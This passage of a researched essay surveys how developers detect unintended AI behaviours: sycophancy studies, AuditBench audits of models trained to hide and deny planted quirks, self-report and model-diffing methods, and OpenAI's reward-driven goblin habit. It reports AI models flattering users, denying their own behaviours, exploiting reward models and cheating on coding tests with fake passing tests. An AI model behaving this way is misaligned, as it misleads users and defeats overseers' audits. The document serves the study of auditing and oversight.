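Anthropic has also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in its automated tests, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a page that checks claims by AI companies.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at real use instead. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each conversation on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations.

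The rate was higher than that average in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were 3% of the total and a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. It was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in the others.

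Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways people push back, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and both new models were less sycophantic on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, as a ChatGPT user had a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information.

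The design may exaggerate the progress because it uses conversations in which older models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training data, since much else changed between versions. One Claude model graded another throughout, although staff checked a small subset of conversations by hand.

Anthropic's 9% and the 63.8% that Klem and Peters found in the Claude app could both be correct. Anthropic graded ordinary requests, in which the user was often right, and counted only excessive agreement. Klem and Peters mostly used conflicts in which the user was in the wrong, and they also counted softened criticism.

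### Which complaints have been tested

The complaint that GPT-4o praised everything led directly to OpenAI's tests, and the later study of open praise supports the tests' main result. Researchers have also tested complaints that chatbots side with users in quarrels and go along with delusions, though they have studied the response to delusions mainly in simulations.

Users also made the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI changed the product in response. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that Sam Altman promised to bring back GPT-4o just over 24 hours after announcing its retirement. OpenAI then said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". A warm reply can still contain the necessary criticism, so this change did not necessarily make GPT-5 more sycophantic, despite the headline. The scores published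 on August 7 describe GPT-5 before the change, so OpenAI would have had to run the test again to find out.

People have continued to complain about other assistants. In *AI Sycophancy*, an anonymous blogger describes a long conversation about history with Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers the blogger found "sugar pure" and dangerous because they were so enjoyable. Nobody appears to have tested this complaint. Anthropic's study included conversations from the period when Opus 4.6 was in use, but it left out requests for information or general opinions, so it probably wouldn't have counted a discussion of history. One person's irritation is weak evidence of a fault, but it concerns smoothness over a long conversation, which most sycophancy tests don't measure.

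### Known faults and the next one

OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2025 shows that a test for one fault may reveal little about even a closely related one. After launching GPT-5, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and wrote new tests, some for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and others for replies to people showing signs of mental illness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* scores the default model of August 15 and its replacement of October 3 by the share of replies that comply with the company's policy.

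| Test | August 15 model | October 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

GPT-5 had just done nearly three times as well as GPT-4o on sycophancy, yet 73% of the August model's replies on the mental health test broke the policy. OpenAI makes tests of this kind deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary conversations would have been far lower. In the August system card, OpenAI had already listed emotional dependency and distress as areas of concern, but it had not finished a test for them. It said they were hard to measure because they seemed to be rare.

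Faults that nobody has yet identified are even harder to test for. OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems block a release, and by August it had an internal standard for sycophancy, which all four of GPT-5's new optional personalities met. But a sycophancy grader checks only for undue agreement and praise, so it would give a perfect score to a reply that candidly criticised a business plan, even if the reply also compared the accounts to a family of goblins.

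The best answer to this objection is that faults recur. Flattery had troubled OpenAI's models before HH and could easily return with a new reward signal, so a permanent test is worth having even if it never detects anything else. Each new test also leaves fewer ways for a release to go wrong. A standard estimate, due to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how far this can go:

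chance that the next fault is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total faults seen.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 faults after release, and 8 of them were of kinds it has seen only once. The next fault then has about a 40% chance of being of a new kind. Perfect tests for every known kind would prevent the other 60%, but every fault that still reached users would be of a kind the company had not seen before. The estimate assumes that future faults come from the same mix as past ones. A new training method could change the mix and make the old tests less useful.

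A broad test of whether a model gives in under pressure might also reveal faults that nobody has listed separately. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's scenarios about spirituality and "bizarre behavior" were valuable because they went beyond OpenAI's own tests.

But a long list of tests offers less protection than it seems to. Some tests stop being informative, as OpenAI found when recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for prohibited content. More generally, scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). This is especially likely when developers train on the score, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

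Adding more tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 100 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The developer can require stronger evidence before a test flags a model, but will then miss more real faults. Otherwise, someone has to read the flagged conversations before every release and decide which results matter.

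## Audits of models with planted behaviours and what they say about unplanted ones

A developer can also look for faults without listing them first, by having an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model, explore a candidate model and report whatever seems wrong. Researchers measure how often such agents succeed by testing them on models with planted behaviours. Earlier tests used only a handful of these models. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 of them with *AuditBench*.

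### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 behaviours. Some, like flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, like a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, depend on the situation.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents, which describe the behaviour outright and report evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed it.

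Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to deny it. Some were trained only to imitate denials, while others were trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also penalises admissions. There was one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of denial training, for a total of 56.

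The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and change its instructions, and in most trials it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must give ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A grader given the answer counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 64 runs per behaviour.

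### How often the agents succeeded

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues a reply whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
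| Petri transcripts | The agent reads simulated conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the target's internal activity pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a second model generates 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent reads all the results. Without scaffolding, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary chat. Agents often ignored the tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

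The 58.0% figure depends heavily on the models trained on documents. With scaffolded text completion, agents succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models that had learned by imitation to deny their planted behaviours, because those models had learned to produce documents about their own behaviour and the tool is used to generate documents. This was the easiest class of models, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. The average was 22.2% on the hardest class, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO. On that class, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

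The easiest class of models to audit is a poor guide to a real audit, because commercial assistants learn their habits from conversations and rewards, not from thousands of reports about their faults. The hardest class may overstate the difficulty, since developers don't train assistants to deny habits that nobody has noticed. Models trained on conversations and then on imitated denials fall between the two, and audits of them by ordinary chat succeeded about 34% of the time.

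### Flattery, deference and rising enthusiasm

One of the 14 planted behaviours is to always flatter the user, "in a sensible and appropriate way". Agents reliably identified it through ordinary chat. They also did well on models that promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond with the user, two behaviours that also show in ordinary replies.

Deference was much harder to find. Models with this behaviour go along with users' errors, whether small or egregious. Agents using ordinary chat found it in only 17 of 64 runs (27%). An agent that asks general questions may never insist on a false claim, so the model has nothing to defer to.

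Agents that could read Petri transcripts found deference in 41 of 64 runs (64%). Petri is an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts from a seed, a short written instruction that suggests something to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and plays the user over several turns, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds, some of which covered sycophancy and encouragement of a user's delusions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, so models would be less likely to recognise a test.

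For AuditBench, the researchers ran 106 of Petri's standard seeds three times on each model, for up to 15 turns. The investigator agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. The summaries helped agents find deference, which shows best over several turns, but made them worse at finding some other behaviours. Agents identified one planted behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs through ordinary chat but in only 37 with Petri's summaries.

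The summaries seem to have distracted the agents that read them. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as ordinary agents did, and in half of these runs they used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which ordinary agents almost never raised. Most of Petri's standard seed instructions concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations, so an open-ended audit can miss problems that the writer of its instructions overlooked. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise reports that automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they receive.

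A third behaviour resembles targeted sycophancy. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model being audited writes the user's messages, agents found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agents then compared how it treated them with how it treated people from other companies.

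Asking the model to invent a user may not work as well on a real assistant. The Anthropic researchers designed half of the conversations used to plant a behaviour to bring it out, which made their effect on the model obvious. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, as few as 2% of users could be susceptible, and the model might seldom invent one of them.

Agents can also notice a behaviour but misidentify it. One set of models becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this explicitly, but agents misread it as sycophancy and so missed the planted behaviour. A developer who received the same report of sycophancy about a real model might test whether the model agreed with false claims, find that it didn't, and dismiss the report.

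### What carries over to a real release

The flattery result gives some reason for optimism, because an inexpensive automated agent reliably found a visible tendency even in models trained to deny it. Such an agent would probably have reported the flattery in GPT-4o's April update. That report might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI went ahead despite its own testers' misgivings.

AuditBench also produced some better evidence about unplanted behaviours by accident. After running their experiments, the researchers had a grader read 11,060 transcripts of investigations and look for behaviours other than the planted ones. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced the fault to a bug that had made a user's message the text to imitate in an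 average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples. They corrected the data, retrained the models and ran all the experiments again. In the worst model, the share of replies with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

The researchers found this implicit tendency without having suspected it. It was unusually easy to recognise, because an assistant that answers itself is plainly broken. Flattery is harder to recognise because it can pass for good manners. The grader flagged other odd behaviours too, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce them in about 17,000 further samples. A developer with a deadline would have to decide how many such leads to investigate.

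The agents also had advantages that the auditor of a real model lacks. They knew there was a planted behaviour because they were instructed to identify it, and they could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. If each successful run with ordinary chat contained just one correct guess, only about 3.6% of all guesses in those tests named the planted behaviour. AuditBench's grader picks out the correct guess, but in a real audit somebody has to investigate all ten.

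Running the agent again makes this problem worse. If each run independently has a 27% chance of revealing deference, ten runs have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once, but they also produce 100 guesses. If runs miss a behaviour because none of them tests the situation that would reveal it, they aren't independent, and repeating them helps much less.

An auditor of a real model also doesn't know when to stop. Suppose the probability that a candidate has a serious unknown tendency is *p*, an audit finds such tendencies at a rate *d*, and it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the tendency is there anyway is

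*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

If *p* is 50% and an audit detects behaviours at AuditBench's best overall rate of 58.0%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the behaviour to 30%. At the 22.2% rate from the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to 44%. The developer doesn't know which rate applies, because no model with a planted behaviour is known to match its own. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

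AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. This test resembles a release decision more closely, but it covers only five models, and sabotage is easier to recognise as a fault than excessive warmth.

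Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had. An agent that reported one of these but missed the planted behaviour would count as having failed, although in a real audit its report might be the most useful result. The planted behaviours are also narrow, and the researchers warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a problem emerges "more diffusely". Each planted behaviour can be described in a sentence, whereas the April update had many small shifts across different situations, from praise for business plans to encouragement of anger, and an auditor would have needed to recognise that they were related.

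### Asking the model about itself

Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies, which could save an auditor a great deal of work. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to make risky choices between lotteries called itself "risk-seeking" when asked. Another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state that its code was insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

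Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models, making only a very small change to each model's parameters. The models gave self-aware answers 100% of the time about lotteries, 85% about insecure code, and 66% and 56% about two versions of a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. The researchers then took the change in internal activity that accompanied self-awareness about lotteries and applied it when asking about code. This produced self-aware answers only about a fifth of the time, so self-awareness in one area seems to be weak evidence of self-awareness in another.

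The questions in these experiments also mention the behaviour being tested. An auditor who thinks to ask "Do you write secure or insecure code?" already suspects the problem. AuditBench is a harder test because the models had to name a behaviour that the question didn't mention. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any denial training, models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. Even 9% is surprising for models that had seen only examples of the behaviour. But these models each had one strongly trained behaviour, whereas an ordinary assistant has many weaker ones.

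Self-reports can still help track a known problem. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly more generally. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings moved back after further training corrected the behaviour. The shifts were clear in models trained on bad trivia answers but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

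Models without planted behaviours are much worse at describing their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. Models almost always predicted that they would not do this. Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which AuditBench is built, predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

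Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means a model perfectly predicts the situations in which it will show more of a behaviour, and 0 means its predictions are useless.

| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.03 |
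| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Showing the models the questions improved their predictions, but asking them about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking them about themselves. Their predictions seem to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, with little information specific to their own behaviour. The models also described themselves too favourably. Given the same description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Three leading commercial models did not do significantly better than the smaller ones.

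These results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues. Intensive training on one behaviour may change a model enough that it can describe the behaviour, while ordinary post-training makes small changes to thousands of behaviours. The tests also differ, because Blandfort and Pawar asked where a model would give in more often. A model could correctly describe itself as too agreeable but fail to predict that it gives in more on law than on physics. But a flat prediction of 0% suggests that these models couldn't report even the general tendency.

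Researchers have tried to train models in the missing ability to describe their own learned behaviours. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, taught models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this on a larger scale. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama, then trained a single small add-on, the introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to a copy with an unknown behaviour and ask it to describe that behaviour.

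On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for agents with the next best tool. Both figures come from the original models, before the researchers corrected the KTO bug. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models also described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with only two without it. The model never stated the aim of these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models.

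Two results are less encouraging for implicit tendencies. The adapter's descriptions were correct 22–26% of the time for behaviours that a model acquired after the researchers built the adapter, but only 8–10% of the time for behaviours already in the model they started from. And when Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to unmodified Llama, many of the behaviours it reported were false and came from the adapter's own training. An auditor of a real model couldn't easily tell these from true reports.

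### Comparing a new version with the old one

A developer updating an assistant can compare it with the previous version, which may reveal a change that would be hard to notice in the new model alone.

Chen and colleagues (2025) provided one way to do this with persona vectors, which represent character traits in a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Starting from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, an automated process collects one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal activity in the two groups:

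*v* = mean(*h* | trait) − mean(*h* | no trait),

where *h* is a list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one of its layers. Adding a multiple of *v* while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A developer can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activity points in the direction of *v*. If the new version pointed further in the sycophantic direction than the old one on the same prompts, that would be a warning, even if every reply looked acceptable by itself.

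These directions may form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "impolite" from successive stages of pre-training and added them to a finished assistant. For "evil", every vector taken after about 3 trillion tokens of training text measurably strengthened the trait. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in a prompt.

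A persona vector needs a description of the trait, so it has the same weakness as a sycophancy test.

Model diffing tries to avoid this by asking what has changed between two models without naming a trait in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activity:

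δ = mean(*h*(after) − *h*(before)).

They then translated δ into words that the model associates with it. They also added an enlarged δ to the fine-tuned model's activity and read what it wrote. One model, which had learned false facts about baking, wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The researchers gave this information to an agent and tested it on 33 models with planted behaviours. With five further exchanges, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat, even with 50 exchanges. The first agent identified specific details for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

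The method's success depends on narrow fine-tuning. When every training example is about cake, a model can improve by becoming biased towards cake on every input, and δ picks up this constant bias. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade was high enough to show that it had identified more than the general subject. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. OpenAI's April update combined several changes to an already broad training process, so it was probably closer to the cases in which the method fails.

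The result also casts doubt on AuditBench and similar tests, because a tool may succeed by detecting the narrow training used to plant the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained their test models. It proposes checking that the internal activity of a model with a planted behaviour looks natural before using the model to judge an auditing tool.

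Some newer methods cope better with mixed training. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two models give to every possible next token *v* after a text *x*:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score(*v*, *x*) after fine-tuning − score(*v*, *x*) before.

They find the tokens with the largest increases at each point in a set of ordinary texts and count which ones keep appearing. This can reveal a word that has become more likely but is still too unlikely for the model to write. The method beat Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text. On a model with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them. If an update increased flattery, the method might show that words of praise had become more likely, but an auditor would still have to recognise the pattern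 in a list of tokens.

The comparison closest to an actual product release is also the simplest. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' replies to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". They checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

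frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts,

accuracy = prompts where it appears more in the predicted model / prompts where it appears.

They tried this on a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview. Without a list of things to look for, the method found harmless differences that nobody had planted and Google hadn't documented. The preview was less conversational and used more structure and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview.

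The method was less successful with a planted assumption. The researchers fine-tuned a small model to assume that the user was a woman, and the method missed this completely. They found that the assumption had never appeared in the replies, because few of the prompts gave the model a reason to mention the user's gender. In another test, the method identified harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial advice with 100% accuracy, but the model gave such advice only 3.4% of the time. A rarer fault could easily be missed among more common differences in style.

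Sheshadri and colleagues examined three of their retrained models with both this method and Minder and colleagues' method. The comparisons revealed side effects that nobody had planted, including invented facts about PRISM-4 and digressions from the subject. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the search to models from different families and presents its results as leads for further tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even between versions of one model, it can be hard to show that fine-tuning caused a particular internal difference.

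A comparison of replies would probably have revealed the April flattery, but only as one item in a list of changes in tone, length and formatting. A comparison with the March version, which users already found too sycophantic, would have shown only the latest increase. Using a version from several months earlier would have shown more of the drift, along with many more differences to sort through.

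## The goblin habit of OpenAI's models, November 2025 to April 2026

From late 2025, successive OpenAI models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI hadn't intended this, just as it hadn't intended GPT-4o to flatter people. But this time it traced the habit to a particular reward signal, and it published the evidence in *Where the goblins came from* on April 29, 2026.

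### How OpenAI noticed the habit

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

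OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. The 175% rise made the word 2.75 times as common, but it could still have been rare, and the company doesn't give the underlying rate. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

Ordinary testing would have had little chance of finding the change. As an invented example, suppose "goblin" had appeared in 1 in 10,000 replies before the launch. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, a tester would need about 96,000 replies from each version to detect a rise to 2.75 in 10,000. Staff testing a model by hand read far fewer, while ChatGPT's users easily generate that many.

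A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a much bigger increase, and OpenAI started looking for the cause.

### From a personality to a reward signal

The first clue came from sorting ChatGPT's traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's style. One option, "Nerdy", produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response is

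(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

The word "goblin" therefore appeared about 78 times as often, on average, in Nerdy responses as in other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet fashion.

Some of this came from the personality's instructions, which were to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to use playful language against pretension, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. A model following them might well mention goblins. But the instructions alone couldn't easily explain why mentions kept growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt personalities.

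Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses the models had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared the scores of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of responses that didn't. For each reward signal *r*, the quantity of interest is the uplift:

uplift = mean(*r* | creature word) − mean(*r* | no creature word).

One signal stood out, the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

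This kind of check follows from Shapira and colleagues' formula, since training amplifies whatever tends to go with higher reward. OpenAI ran it only after the goblin habit had appeared, and only for that habit. If someone had run it before training, with creature words on the list, it would probably have predicted the habit.

The 76.2% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, and the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets were independent, a signal unrelated to creature words would be positive in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. If someone checked ten such signals, the chance that at least one would reach that level is about one in eight. With hundreds of datasets, coincidence could be ruled out. Even with 21, it would be odd if the signal that stood out by chance were also the one that trained the personality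 where the goblins were concentrated.

The percentage also doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness of the responses that contained it. The signal was built to score playfulness, and responses with goblins in them may have been more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would have made the word more common in either case.

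### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of goblin mentions occurred without those instructions. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training, both with and without the instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Two rates can rise by the same factor and still look very different to someone reading samples. Suppose the Nerdy rate triples from 1% to 3%, while the rate elsewhere starts 78 times lower and also triples, from 0.013% to 0.038%. The reader would see many new goblins in the Nerdy samples and hardly any in the others.

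A single change shared by all contexts would produce this pattern. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by δ in every context, the word's odds are multiplied by e^δ, and for a rare word the probability rises by almost the same factor. With δ = 1.1, it about triples. The instructions still determine the word's starting probability, but training can raise that probability even under instructions that were not used in training.

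OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. That wording seems about right, because some other part of training could have raised both rates together. The cleanest way to rule this out would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a run.

Researchers outside the company have since tried to reproduce the spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins. They varied the instructions placed before the training examples. One version used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In some runs, the model first learned a habit without special instructions and was then trained again with them. The table gives the share of answers that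 mentioned goblins after training.

| Training | Tested with the special instructions | Tested with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Special instructions only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No special instructions | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No special instructions, then special ones | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the model was trained only under special instructions, the habit barely spread, at least in absolute terms. Once the model had learned the habit without those instructions, further training under them raised the rate almost everywhere. This matters for OpenAI's case because the company's later models may have learned from goblin-filled examples that didn't include the Nerdy instructions.

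Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the training instructions resemble the model's default character, the helpful assistant it plays when given no other instructions. They measured this resemblance in the models' internal activity before training. Across 120 fine-tuned models with four different habits, the further the instructions were from the default, the less the habit spread beyond them (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). On this account, a habit rewarded under "You are a helpful assistant" would be more likely to spread than one rewarded under an eccentric persona, so a developer can't assume that rewarding a habit only under certain instructions will confine it to them.

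The goblin runs used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and every training example contained a goblin. The same study used reinforcement learning to train a different habit, cheating on programming problems by supplying a fake test that always passes. Qwen3-4B learned to cheat under instructions to act as an expert programmer. It cheated on 49.8% of problems under those instructions and on 53.6% under instructions that expressly forbade it. Rewards can therefore also produce behaviour that spreads well beyond the instructions used in training.

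### The training-data loop and GPT-5.5

Developers often reuse responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop that makes a tic more common. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and its responses go into the examples for further training. A model trained on those examples is more likely to produce the tic from the start.

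Suppose that reinforcement learning doubles the frequency of a word in each new model, starting from 1 reply in 10,000. If every model begins from clean examples, each ends at 2 in 10,000. If each instead begins where the last one ended, the fourth ends at 16 in 10,000, though real imitation would be less exact. Removing the reward then would stop the growth, but the fifth model would still start at 16 in 10,000 because the word is now in the examples.

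GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It had started training before OpenAI identified the cause of the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's supervised fine-tuning data. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

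The data could explain why the habit survived into GPT-5.5, but it's less clear why the habit grew. The Nerdy reward may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training, or the examples may have contained more goblins than before. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed.

Because of this loop, a fault in a new model may come from an earlier model's training. An auditor who examined every reward used for GPT-5.5 could have missed the cause if an earlier reward had already affected the data.

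### The remedies and their limits

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. That personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have cut the total by about that much even if the model hadn't changed. The drop therefore isn't evidence that the habit had weakened elsewhere.

The company then removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. These measures address the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's account ends with that model, so it doesn't show how well they worked on a later one. Filtering out particular words also doesn't remove other habits the same reward encouraged. If the Nerdy reward had also taught the models to be whimsical at the wrong moments, removing the creature words would mostly make that harder to notice.

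OpenAI instead used written instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, where staff had noticed the mentions of goblins during testing. It told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

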